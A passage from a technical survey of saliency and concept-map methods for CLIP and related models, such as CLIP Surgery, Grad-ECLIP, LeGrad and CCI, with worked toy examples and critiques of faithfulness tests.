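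Newer methods are still often compared with MaskCLIP. For example, *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) describes a method that needs no training and uses the value vectors as its reference configuration.

### CLIP Surgery

Li and colleagues' method, CLIP Surgery, keeps attention between patches but computes the weights by comparing value vectors with each other:

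$$\mathrm{softmax}(s\,VV^{\top})\,V$$

The rows of $V$ are the value vectors, $s$ is a scaling factor, and the softmax function turns each row of similarities into weights that add up to 1. Each patch's output therefore comes mostly from patches with similar content. In the two-patch example with $s = 1$, the dog patch's own value vector gets 73% of the weight in its output, and the similarity with "dog" is 0.94 for the dog patch and 0.35 for the grass patch.

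CLIP Surgery makes this change in several of the later layers. Changing those layers directly would disrupt the input to each following layer, so the method leaves the original computation unchanged and collects the new attention outputs in a second path. This path skips the feed-forward blocks, the small networks that process each token separately after attention, because Li and colleagues found that the blocks' outputs matched the correct labels poorly.

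The last step removes what a patch has in common with all the queries. Li and colleagues noticed that the map for an empty text had many of the same bright spots as the maps for real labels. They therefore subtract a weighted average over all $n$ queries. With $z_i$ for a patch's vector and $t_j$ for the text embeddings, their formulas simplify to

$$z_i\cdot t - z_i\cdot\bar t = z_i\cdot(t-\bar t), \qquad \bar t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w_j t_j$$

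where the weights $w_j$ are larger for queries that match the whole image well. If a patch of sky scores 0.24 for "dog" and 0.24 on average, it drops to 0. A dog patch with 0.25 for "dog" and 0.20 on average keeps 0.05.

This is the text half of mean-centring, with the average taken over the user's own queries, so the map for "dog" depends on what else is on the list. With only one query, the average equals the query and the map would be zero everywhere, so Li and colleagues subtract the embedding of an empty text instead. The query can also be a non-text embedding. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) describes using CLIP Surgery with embeddings of geographic locations, after subtracting an average vector from them.

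On PASCAL Context, the new attention path raised the score contrast from −16.7% to 31.2%, and removing the shared part raised it further to 34.3%. Changing the attention only in the last layer gave 29.1%, so most of the improvement comes from the same layer that MaskCLIP modifies. As a segmentation method, CLIP Surgery reached an average IoU of 29.3%, compared with 22.4% for MaskCLIP.

Li and colleagues present their maps as explanations of the original CLIP because all the weights are unchanged. But the second path is a computation that CLIP doesn't perform when it embeds an image. The evidence for the design is that its maps match human outlines, which supports their plausibility but not their faithfulness to the model.

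### Splitting the score among patches

Contribution maps divide the image-text score among the patches. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) showed how to do this without changing the network. The notation here follows *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025).

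Each transformer layer adds two vectors to the class token, one from attention (MSA) and one from the feed-forward block (MLP). The final class token is therefore its starting value plus everything the $L$ layers added. If $Z^l$ holds the tokens after layer $l$, $\hat Z^l$ holds them between the layer's two blocks, and $P$ is the projection into the shared space, the image embedding is

$$M_{\text{img}}(I)=P[Z^0]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat Z^l)]_{\text{cls}}$$

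The attention term splits further. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute their own weights and values in parallel, and each head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. Token $i$ therefore adds this vector through head $h$ of layer $l$:

$$m_{i,l,h}=P\,W_O^{l,h}\big(\alpha_{\text{cls},i}^{l,h}\,v_i^{l,h}\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the class token's attention weight, $v$ is the value vector, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. Multiplying by the text embedding gives a single number, $A_{i,l,h}(T)=\langle m_{i,l,h},M_{\text{text}}(T)\rangle$, and the score becomes

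$$S(I,T)=\epsilon+\sum_{i,l,h}A_{i,l,h}(T)$$

The sum runs over every token, layer and head, with the class token as $i=0$, and $\epsilon$ is the remainder.

For a model with 12 layers, 12 heads and 197 tokens, the sum has 28,368 terms. Each patch's value on the map is the sum of its 144 terms.

Two normalisation steps complicate this split. Cosine similarity divides the score by the length of the image embedding, so every term needs the same division. CLIP also rescales the class token just before the projection, using the mean and standard deviation of its coordinates. Gandelsman and colleagues treat these values as fixed for each image. The split is then exact for that image, but it doesn't predict how the score would change if someone covered a patch, because the rescaling and the other tokens would change too.

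The terms also cover only direct effects. Replacing the attention outputs of all but the last four layers with their averages over many images barely changed CLIP's accuracy, so the class token gets most of its useful information late. By then, attention has mixed information between the patch tokens, so the map shows which patch tokens the class token took information from, but that information may have come from pixels in other patches.

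### The size of the remainder

The remainder $\epsilon$ contains the class token's starting value and the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. A map of the patches leaves out this remainder and the terms for $i=0$, which the class token receives from itself, because none of these has a place on the image grid.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their importance by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet images. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images that three OpenCLIP models then classified correctly from class names:

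| Model | Unchanged | Feed-forward outputs averaged | Class token's own terms averaged too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0 | 76.3 | 76.3 |

The accuracy losses are small, but they don't measure what share of the score the remainder makes up. If the remainder added 0.10 to every image's score for every class, replacing it with its average would change nothing, even though it made up 40% of a score of 0.25. Kazmierczak and colleagues call the remainder small, but the accuracy test supports this only for the part that varies between images and affects the choice of class. A single pass provides every term, so the remainder's share would be easy to measure directly.

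CLIP models with a convolutional backbone avoid most of this problem. Their image embedding is the output of one attention layer, so *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) writes it as a sum over heads and tokens with no remainder.

### Maps for single heads

Adding up the terms for each head separately gives one map per head. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for the texts that best accounted for the variation in each head's output. In a ViT-L model, the texts for one head in layer 22 were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and other shapes, while those for another head were mostly about colour. The red ball's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so single-head maps could help distinguish them by showing which head a contribution came through.

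Some of these labels also predict how changing a head's output affects the model. In a test with birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each head associated with locations with its average. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, while the best of five random choices of heads reached 57.7%. But many heads have no clear role, and their individual maps are hard to interpret.

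### Resemblance and contribution

For a single attention head, the two kinds of map differ by one factor. MaskCLIP compares $F(v_i)$ with the text, while the contribution is that same product multiplied by the attention weight $a_i$. In the following made-up example, every $F(v_i)$ has length 1:

| Patch | Similarity to "dog" | Attention weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face of a large dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
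| Flank of the same dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Small dog in the distance | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Sky, storing global information | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.096 |

The small dog resembles the query as closely as any patch but adds almost nothing to the total of 0.232. The sky resembles the query least but adds nearly as much as the large dog's face. The similarity map, like ConVis, is therefore suited to finding every dog, while the contribution map is suited to explaining the whole image's score.

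The bright sky correctly shows where the class token got its information, though it could look like an error. CHILI, a method by Kazmierczak and colleagues that builds on this decomposition, first removes such spots with a median filter, which replaces each cell with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The filtered map is easier to read, but its cells no longer add up to the patches' share of the score.

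### Concept maps inside an image generator

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of resemblance to Flux, a model that generates images from text. Flux processes image patches and the words of the prompt in the same attention layers. ConceptAttention adds a token for each concept, such as "dragon". This token takes in information from the patches and the other concepts, but the patches take in nothing from it, so the generated image stays the same. To make the map, ConceptAttention takes the dot product of each patch's attention output with each concept's, converts the results to shares across the concepts, and averages them over the last ten of these layers.

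The method also works on existing photographs if noise is first added to match the generator's usual input. On a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, it reached an average IoU of 71.0%, against 54.5% for Gandelsman and colleagues' CLIP maps. Maps from Flux's value vectors reached 29.8%, far below those from its attention outputs. This is the reverse of the pattern in CLIP, probably because training a generator to produce every patch of the picture shapes every patch's output.

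The same comparison reverses an earlier ranking. Gandelsman and colleagues had reported 54.5% for their own maps and 47.5% for the best older method. Helbling and colleagues also give 54.5% for Gandelsman's maps but 62.0% for that older method, so the order evidently depends on details of the setup.

### Explanation and segmentation

Even an accurate ConceptAttention map explains only Flux, not a classifier built on CLIP. The same problem arises in open-vocabulary segmentation, where the goal is to outline whatever a phrase names. Many systems use CLIP to encode the phrase and a second network to draw the outline, and the better the second network is, the less we can learn about CLIP from the outline.

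MaskCLIP+, from the same paper as MaskCLIP, trains a separate segmentation network on MaskCLIP's output, which raised the average IoU on PASCAL Context from 21.7% to 31.1%. In one photograph, MaskCLIP labelled a teddy bear "bedclothes", the closest class on the list, while MaskCLIP+ labelled it as part of the chair it sat on. The MaskCLIP+ label reflects what the new network learned, so it would be misleading as an explanation of CLIP.

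Li and colleagues similarly pass the brightest points of a CLIP Surgery map to the Segment Anything Model, which draws an outline around them. Because the outline doesn't come from CLIP, it may perfectly trace a whole dog even if the points lie only on the dog's face. *DeCLIP* (2025) goes further and retrains CLIP's features with guidance from another vision model, so a map made from them explains the new backbone, not the CLIP that an existing classifier uses.

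Methods that need no training avoid the second network, but their masks still depend on choices made to improve accuracy. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* reports results on one dataset at whichever background threshold worked best. A mask that outlines an object poorly can still explain the model's score well. If CLIP's score for "duck" came mostly from the water, a faithful contribution map would be bright on the water and dark on the duck.

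## Maps from gradients and from masking

Similarity and contribution maps describe what CLIP computed for an image. Gradient and masking methods measure how the image-text score would respond to a change. Gradient methods use a tiny change, which gives the score's sensitivity to each part of the image, while masking methods remove a whole region.

### Three patches, four answers

Suppose an image has three patches and its embedding is their average. Patches A and B are both (1, 0), patch C is (0, 1), and the text query is (1, 0). The average is (0.667, 0.333), which has length 0.745, so the score is 0.667/0.745 = 0.894.

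The patches' similarities to the query are 1, 1 and 0. Each patch makes up a third of the average, so before the division by 0.745, their contributions are 1/3, 1/3 and 0. C is neutral by both measures.

Removal gives a different result. Without C, the embedding is (1, 0) and the score rises by 0.106 to 1. Without A, the embedding is (0.5, 0.5) and the score falls by 0.187 to 0.707. C affects the score because it turns the embedding away from the query.

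For the gradient, write $e$ for the embedding, $s$ for the score and $t$ for the query, scaled to length 1:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e}=\frac{1}{\lVert e\rVert}\Big(t-s\,\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert}\Big)$$

Here this is (0.268, −0.537). Multiplying it by each patch's vector and dividing by 3 gives a quantity known as gradient times input.

| Patch | Similarity | Contribution | Gradient times input | Fall in score when removed |
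|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.333 | 0.089 | 0.187 |
| B | 1 | 0.333 | 0.089 | 0.187 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.179 | −0.106 |

By gradient, C has the largest effect of the three. By removal, A and B do.

The three gradient values must add up to zero because doubling all the patches would double the embedding's length but leave its angle to the query unchanged. Gradient times input therefore can't divide a cosine similarity among the patches. Unless every value is zero, it also gives some patches positive values and others negative ones, however poorly the query fits the image.

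Removal values don't add up to the score either. Removing A and B together lowers the score by 0.894, more than twice the sum of their separate effects, because when only one is removed, the other partly makes up for it.

### Grad-CAM with a text query

Grad-CAM can produce a concept map by using the image-text score in place of the class score, with the formula otherwise unchanged. In the toy example, this gives 0.089 for A and B, and the ReLU sets C to 0.

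On real images, the ReLU can remove most of the map. *gScoreCAM* reports that, over 4,000 random samples from a convolutional CLIP, about 47% of Grad-CAM's channel weights were negative. The average map was negative everywhere before the ReLU. The cancellation in the toy example helps explain why negative values are so common, but CLIP's convolutional networks combine positions by attention, so their values need not cancel exactly.

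On a vision transformer, the user also has to choose a layer. CLIP's score doesn't depend on the patch tokens that leave the last layer, so their gradients are all zero. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) take the tokens from the second-to-last layer instead. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) use layer 8 of 12 because it gave the best results, and include the class token when averaging the gradients. Wall and colleagues point out that a popular software library takes the tokens just before a layer's attention step.

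Zhao and colleagues found that their version often highlighted points unrelated to the query. They concluded that a transformer's tokens are poor substitutes for convolutional feature maps.

### Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP, their alternative, uses the last layer's value vectors as feature maps. Let $o$ be the vector that the last attention layer adds to the class token, and let $v_{ic}$ be coordinate $c$ of patch $i$'s value vector. The map is

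$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big),\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c},\qquad \lambda_i=\Phi(q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_i)$$

The weight $w_c$ is the score's sensitivity to coordinate $c$. The factor $\lambda_i$ depends on how well the class token's query vector matches the patch's key vector, and $\Phi$ rescales these matches to between 0 and 1.

If everything after the attention layer were linear, the sum over $c$ would be MaskCLIP's comparison of a patch with the text. Multiplying that sum by the real attention weight would give the patch's contribution through the last layer. Grad-ECLIP differs from this calculation in two ways.

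The gradient accounts for the division by the embedding's length. Leaving aside CLIP's other nonlinear steps, a patch gets a positive value only if its similarity to the text exceeds the image's score times the patch's similarity to the whole-image embedding. If the image's score is 0.25 and the patch's similarity to the image embedding is 0.6, the threshold is 0.15. If that patch has a similarity of 0.10 to the text, it makes a positive contribution, but Grad-ECLIP leaves it dark because it falls below the threshold.

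The weight $\lambda_i$ also differs from CLIP's attention weight because Zhao and colleagues left out the softmax, which they found gave almost all the weight to a few patches. For four patches with match scores of 8, 5, 2 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.95, 0.05, 0.002 and 0.0003, while rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 gives 1, 0.63, 0.25 and 0. The method also merges the layer's attention heads into one for this step, although CLIP computes separate weights in each head. The map is easier to read as a result, but it overstates the influence of patches to which the class token gave almost no weight.

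The method is fast because the gradient passes back through only the top of the network. On one graphics card, computing a map took 0.017 seconds, compared with 0.011 for Grad-CAM and 6.2 for RISE.

Grad-ECLIP also produces maps for verbs. In one photograph, "holding" highlighted a person's hands, and "standing" highlighted the legs and sticks upright in the snow. For "banana", the map covered the yellow surface in a photograph and in a coloured drawing, but followed the curved outline in a pencil sketch. Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP relies more on colour than on shape when both are available. The maps can't confirm this, because they don't separate an area's colour from its texture or shading. Recolouring the banana blue and measuring the fall in the score would be a more direct test.

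### LeGrad

LeGrad differentiates the score with respect to the attention weights themselves. For each layer $l$, it averages all the tokens into one vector $\bar z^l$ and takes the product $s^l=\bar z^l\cdot t$ with the text embedding. If $A^l_{h,i,j}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives token $j$ in head $h$, the value of patch $j$ is

$$\hat E^l_j=\frac{1}{N_h(n+1)}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\Big(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{h,i,j}}\Big)^{+}$$

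where $N_h$ is the number of heads, $n$ is the number of patches, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. LeGrad averages these values over the layers and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

The derivative measures how much the score would rise if the tokens attended slightly more to patch $j$, so it doesn't depend directly on how much they attend to it now. In the toy example, if the embedding is a weighted sum of the patches and the score is a plain product, the derivatives are 1, 1 and 0, the same as the similarities. A small dog in the distance can therefore be as bright in the map as a large one in front, even if the class token hardly attends to it. Patches of sky that receive a lot of attention regardless of the query tend to stay dark, because more attention to them wouldn't raise the score.

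CLIP does not compute the scores $s^l$ that LeGrad explains. They are related to the score CLIP reports, but a separate test is needed to show that LeGrad's maps apply to that score.

LeGrad also works on SigLIP, which, like its successor SigLIP 2, uses an attention layer instead of a class token. Bousselham and colleagues differentiate with respect to that layer's weights. With every method they tried, SigLIP's maps had bright background areas that stayed the same for all queries. They therefore make a second map for the uninformative text "a photo of" and set the concept map to zero wherever the second map exceeds 0.8. This removes the false bright areas, but it would also erase any object inside one.

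### Gradients to choose channels, masks to weight them

gScoreCAM combines gradients with masking. It was designed for convolutional versions of CLIP, one of which has 3,072 feature maps in its last layer, each a 12 × 12 grid. After one pass forward and one back, it keeps the 300 feature maps with the largest average gradients. It enlarges each one to the size of the image and multiplies the image by it, which leaves visible only what that feature map highlights. CLIP then scores the masked image against the query:

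$$M=\sum_{k\in\text{top }300}\mathrm{softmax}(s_k)\,A^k,\qquad s_k=S\big(I\odot \mathrm{up}(A^k),\,T\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{up}$ stands for the enlargement. An earlier method, ScoreCAM, does the same with all the feature maps. Using only 300 of them cut the time per saliency map from 56 seconds to 7.4, and the saliency maps located objects about as well.

The gradients may matter less than one would expect from the method's design. On photographs of single objects, the method drew a correct box around the object in 55.1% of cases with 300 feature maps chosen at random, and in 56.6% when it used gradients to choose them. On more crowded photographs, the figures were 18.6% and 20.8%.

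The softmax makes every weight positive, so even a feature map whose masked image matches the query poorly adds to the result. How much it adds depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores are plain cosine similarities between 0.15 and 0.30, the largest weight is only 16% higher than the smallest. If the program first multiplies them by CLIP's learned factor of 100, the ratio of largest to smallest exceeds three million to one, and a single feature map may determine the whole saliency map.

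### Why this phrase and not another

A map for one phrase does not account for competing phrases. *gScoreCAM* includes a well-known photograph of an apple with a paper label that reads "iPod". CLIP gives "iPod" a probability of 99.7% and "Granny Smith" 0.1%, yet the map for "Granny Smith" highlights the apple and the map for "iPod" highlights the paper. Both maps are reasonable, but neither explains why CLIP scored "iPod" so much higher.

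To explain the choice, one can differentiate the probability of a phrase instead of its score. The softmax turns the scores $s_k$ of several queries into probabilities $p_k$, after multiplying them by a factor $\tau$, which is up to 100 in CLIP. The gradient for the first query is then

$$\nabla\log p_1=\tau\sum_{k\neq1}p_k\,(\nabla s_1-\nabla s_k)$$

Each term is a difference between two sensitivities, like Lin and colleagues' map for "dog" minus "cat", and more probable rivals count for more.

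Suppose a photo shows a husky in the snow. The score for "dog" has a sensitivity of 0.05 to the face, 0.02 to the collar and 0.01 to the snow. For "wolf", the values are 0.04, −0.01 and 0.04. The map for "dog" alone is brightest on the face, the region that best explains why "dog" fits the picture. Subtracting the "wolf" values gives 0.01, 0.03 and −0.03, so the map for "dog" rather than "wolf" is brightest on the collar, the region that best explains why "dog" fits better.

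With a longer list of queries, the closest rival query usually dominates, because the factor $\tau$ magnifies small differences in score. Adding "husky" to the list could completely change the map for "dog", even if the image and the score for "dog" stayed the same. Anyone who publishes such a map needs to also publish the list of queries.

Masking can use probabilities too, but they don't change in proportion to the scores. If the score for "dog" leads its only rival by 0.05, its probability is 99.3%. If covering one patch reduces the lead to 0.03, the probability falls only to 95.3%, while if covering another removes the lead, it falls to 50%. Covering the second patch therefore reduces the lead two and a half times as much as covering the first, but reduces the probability about 12 times as much.

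### From a region to an embedding

One can also start with a region and look for the embedding that would highlight it. Bousselham, Chaybouti and colleagues (2024), in *MaskInversion*, do this with CLIP frozen. The user draws a mask $m$ over the image, with 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The method begins with a copy of the image's own embedding, makes a LeGrad map $E$ for it from the last layer, and adjusts the embedding $u$ step by step to reduce the loss

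$$1-\frac{2\sum_j E_j m_j}{\sum_j E_j+\sum_j m_j}+\alpha\big(1-\cos(u,z_{\text{cls}})\big)$$

The fraction measures the overlap between map and mask. For a mask of (1, 1, 0, 0) and a map of (0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1), the fraction is 2.4/3.8, or 0.63, so this part of the loss is 0.37. The last term is optional and keeps $u$ close to the original image embedding $z_{\text{cls}}$. Bousselham and colleagues found this term useful for descriptions that depend on the rest of the scene, but not for naming a single object.

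Making a new map at every step is fast if the score is a plain product of $u$ with the average token. The derivative of that average with respect to the attention weights is then the same for every $u$, so the program computes it once and each new map takes only one multiplication.

Comparing the finished vector with text embeddings can find a phrase for the region. This is useful when someone sees a suspicious area on a map but doesn't know which concept to ask about. Cropping the region would lose its surroundings, and averaging its patch tokens would be unreliable because they match text poorly.

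The answer isn't unique, however. With 196 patches, the map has at most 196 independent values, while the embedding has 512 in the smaller CLIP models. So at almost any point, the embedding can change slightly in at least 316 independent directions without changing the map. For a mask over a red ball, an embedding near "red" and one near "ball" might fit equally well. The method starts from the embedding of the whole image, and that starting point then determines which one it finds.

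### Blocking attention to groups of patches

As the toy example showed, removing patches one at a time can understate their importance. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) avoids this by removing similar patches together. Its method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), groups CLIP's patch tokens with K-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar vectors in the same cluster. The paper's illustrations use seven clusters per image.

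For each cluster, CCI runs the image encoder again and blocks all attention to the patches in it. Before the softmax, it sets their attention values to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. It does this in every layer and every head, so information from those patches can't reach the class token by way of other patches. The method then records how far the score falls. If $s$ is the original score and $s_k$ is the score without cluster $k$, each patch in the cluster gets the value

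$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_m (s-s_m)}$$

In the toy example, K-means with two clusters groups A and B together and leaves C alone. The fall is 0.894 for A and B together and −0.106 for C, which gives values of 1.13 for A and B and −0.13 for C.

Dividing each fall in score by the sum of the falls causes trouble when the falls nearly cancel. Suppose removing one cluster lowers the score by 0.03 and removing another raises it by 0.04. The sum is −0.01, so the first cluster gets a value of −3 and the second gets 4, and the map is bright where removal raises the score. This could happen with a query that barely fits the image. Plotting the raw falls would be safer.

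With seven clusters, CCI needs only eight passes through the encoder, compared with 8,001 in one implementation of RISE. CCI also does not change the pixels, whereas RISE darkens parts of the picture and so creates images unlike any in CLIP's training data. But CCI's maps have lower resolution, since two dogs in the same cluster get the same value even if CLIP depends mostly on one of them.

### Deletion and insertion tests

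Researchers commonly test the faithfulness of a map by removing pixels in the order that it ranks them. In a deletion test, the most important pixels go first, and a faithful map should make the model's accuracy drop quickly. In an insertion test, the pixels appear in the same order on a blank canvas, and accuracy should rise quickly. The result of each test is the average accuracy over all steps:

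$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{del}}^{(n)},\qquad \text{Insertion}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ins}}^{(n)}$$

If accuracy over four deletion steps is 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the deletion score is their mean, 0.30. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion.

Agarwal and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet's validation images with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Each of the 100 steps changed about 0.5% of the pixels, so a test covered half the image. Deletion replaced pixels with random noise. The maps were for the correct label, and accuracy is the share of images for which that label scored highest:

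| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention, no query | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |

CCI did best on both tests, and also at matching photographs with captions. After deletion, the right image was among CLIP's top five choices 10.6% of the time with CCI's maps and 26.7% with Grad-ECLIP's (lower is better).

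The deletion test favors CCI because CCI looks for the regions whose removal lowers the score most, which is what the test measures. CCI's lead still wasn't guaranteed, since CCI blocks attention while the test adds noise to pixels. The lead shows that CCI's ranking carries over from one kind of removal to another, but not that CCI is better at measuring contribution or sensitivity. CCI's lead over Grad-ECLIP is also smaller for insertion (0.034) than for deletion (0.066).

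The comparison also seems to combine results from two sets of experiments. The figures for all the older methods match those of Zhao and colleagues to four decimal places, which would be very unlikely if Agarwal and colleagues had repeated the tests with fresh random noise. The ranking is fair only if both groups used the same noise, canvas and label wording.

A revised version of *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) adds an overall measure, the insertion score minus the deletion score. It is 0.137 for Grad-ECLIP, 0.070 for CLIP Surgery and −0.074 for Grad-CAM. Even a random order would probably give a negative value, because the deletion test always leaves at least half the image intact and the insertion test never shows more than half. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that a map is worse than chance. Neither group reports a random-order baseline.

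The revision also adds significance tests, which compare two methods' accuracies at each step and treat the steps as separate observations. Each step changes only 0.5% of the pixels, so neighbouring steps give nearly the same measurement, and the p-values below 0.001 overstate the evidence. Even so, the tests found no significant difference between Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery on insertion.

CCI has the best deletion result, although its maps have only one value per cluster and are flatter than CLIP Surgery's. Flatness alone therefore can't explain CLIP Surgery's poor deletion result, which *Grad-ECLIP* attributes to maps that give all parts of an object similar values and so don't identify the most important pixels.

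The deletion test supports part of Grad-ECLIP's design. Setting every $\lambda_i$ to 1 raised the deletion figure only from 0.246 to 0.254, so the gradient weights account for most of the method's performance on this test. Using only the last layer gave the best overall result. Bousselham and colleagues similarly found that LeGrad needed few layers on a ViT-B/16 but did better with more on larger models.

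Their own tests removed up to 90% of the pixels, so the numbers aren't comparable with those in the table. On an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, removing the areas each map marked brightest first, where lower is better, gave an average accuracy of 14.0% for LeGrad, 14.3% for Gandelsman and colleagues' contribution maps, and 22.9% for Grad-CAM. Removing the darkest areas first, where higher is better, gave 52.3%, 52.8% and 45.3%, respectively. LeGrad and the contribution maps score almost the same, but LeGrad processed 96 images per second and the contribution method fewer than four.

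On the largest model, Grad-CAM's maps were misleading. Removing the brightest areas first left an average accuracy of 56.3%, while removing the darkest first lowered it to 41.0%, so reversing the maps would have improved them.

### Errors caused by the background

Agarwal and colleagues also used CCI to estimate how often the background causes CLIP's mistakes. They made a map for each wrong label and checked whether the map overlapped more with the object or with its surroundings. On ImageNet, they attributed 9.1% of the errors to the background. Another 46.6% were confusions between similar classes, such as chimpanzees and siamangs.

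They then tested the effect of backgrounds directly. They used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, from beaches to kitchens, producing 33,000 pictures. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 percentage points lower on these pictures than on the original photographs. CLIP mislabelled 47.8% of the new pictures, but by the map-based measure, the background caused only 15.6% of these errors. That is about 7.5% of the new pictures, less than a third of the fall in accuracy.

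Some of the gap may be because the editor altered the objects too. But a saliency map can miss this kind of error because it can only highlight what is in the picture. Suppose the water around a swan normally helps CLIP choose "swan", and the editor replaces it with a railway track. If CLIP now picks another white bird, the map for that label may cover only the bird, even though the missing water caused the mistake.

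## Maps for concepts that are not in the image

A saliency method produces a map for any phrase, even when the concept is not in the picture. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Hallucinations* that standard methods highlight parts of a photograph of a horse and a dog when the query is "sheep".

Such a hallucinated map can still be faithful. If CLIP gives the photograph a high score for "sheep" because of the horse's body, a map that highlights the body explains the score correctly. The error may therefore be in the score or in how the map is made.

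### High scores for missing parts

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether CLIP is a reliable source of concepts for concept bottleneck models, which score an image for a list of concepts and then predict its class from those scores alone. Of the 29 such models they list, 28 use CLIP.

Each test combined a class, a part that belongs to it, and a second class without that part. One combination was the Model T car, "wheel" and turnstiles. The researchers compared CLIP's average score for "wheel" on Model Ts with visible wheels, Model Ts without visible wheels, and turnstiles. They did this for bird species in CUB, architectural styles in a dataset called MonumAI, and ImageNet classes. The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100:

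| Dataset | Right class, part visible | Right class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often images without the part got a higher average score than images with it. Random scores would fail half the time. On ImageNet, images of the right class scored 4.36 points higher even when the part was missing, and a visible part added only 0.17. CLIP's score for "wheel" seems to depend mostly on whether the picture shows a kind of object that has wheels.

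The comparison has some flaws. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that the images without the part include more close-ups, which may raise their scores. For CUB, an automatic detector decided which parts were visible, and some of its labels look doubtful. One test requires photographs of a whip-poor-will without a "brown or grayish body", but the bird always has one, so the detector probably missed it. The comparison species, the rock wren, is also greyish brown. However, the ImageNet and MonumAI results don't depend on this detector, and they are similar.

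A contribution map must assign all of the patches' share of the score to locations in the image, even when the concept is not visible. If an image of a Model T without visible wheels scores almost as high for "wheel" as one with them, much of that score will probably appear on the bodywork.

### CHILI

Kazmierczak and colleagues designed CHILI to keep only the part of the score that comes from the concept itself. It smooths the contribution maps of CLIP's individual attention heads with a median filter, then weights each head by how well its maps usually match the outlines of concepts.

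To find the weights, CHILI uses training images with outlined concepts. It picks a concept present in each image, keeps the patches where the head's map is above its own average, and computes the IoU between those patches and the outline. The weight of head $h$ in layer $l$ is the average of

$$1-e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}$$

over these images, where $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight rises. With $\alpha = 2$, a head whose IoU is always 0.4 gets a weight of 0.55, and one whose IoU is always 0.1 gets 0.18. CHILI multiplies each head's map by its weight $w$ to get the "object" part, and by $1-w$ to get the "context" part. The new score is the sum of the object parts.

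Suppose both heads add 0.04 to the score for "wheel" at a patch on the car's door. After weighting, they add 0.022 and 0.007, so the patch's score falls from 0.08 to 0.029. But CHILI can't separate object from context within a head, because the object and context parts of the head's response have the same pattern and differ only in strength. If a head that usually finds wheels responds to a door, CHILI counts more than half of that response as evidence of a wheel.

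The new score was better at distinguishing images that contain a part from images of the same class that lack it. The AUROC rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. These results are still poor, since random guessing gives 0.5. On CUB, a rival method that also adjusts attention heads did almost as well, at 0.532. CHILI's maps matched the outlines of ImageNet objects slightly better than the unweighted maps did, with an average IoU of 60.2% against 57.1%. For parts of objects, it rose from 46.2% to 47.7%.

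Using the object score in a bottleneck model lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. On CUB, accuracy fell from 65.05% to 64.90%. Kazmierczak and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies mainly on the objects. I doubt this, because an AUROC of 0.533 means the object score hardly changes when the part is visible. The score probably still contains the association between parts and species, which would also keep accuracy up.

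### How one map leaks into another

Bilgiç and colleagues trace hallucinated maps to a different cause, the overlap between text embeddings. Let $a$ be the embedding of "dog" and $b$ the embedding of "sheep", both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of $c$. One can split $b$ into a part along $a$ and a part $b_\perp$ perpendicular to it:

$$b = c\,a + b_\perp$$

Write $V(t)$ for the map that a method produces for text embedding $t$. If the method is linear in the text, the map of a sum is the sum of the maps, so

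$$V(b) = c\,V(a) + V(b_\perp)$$

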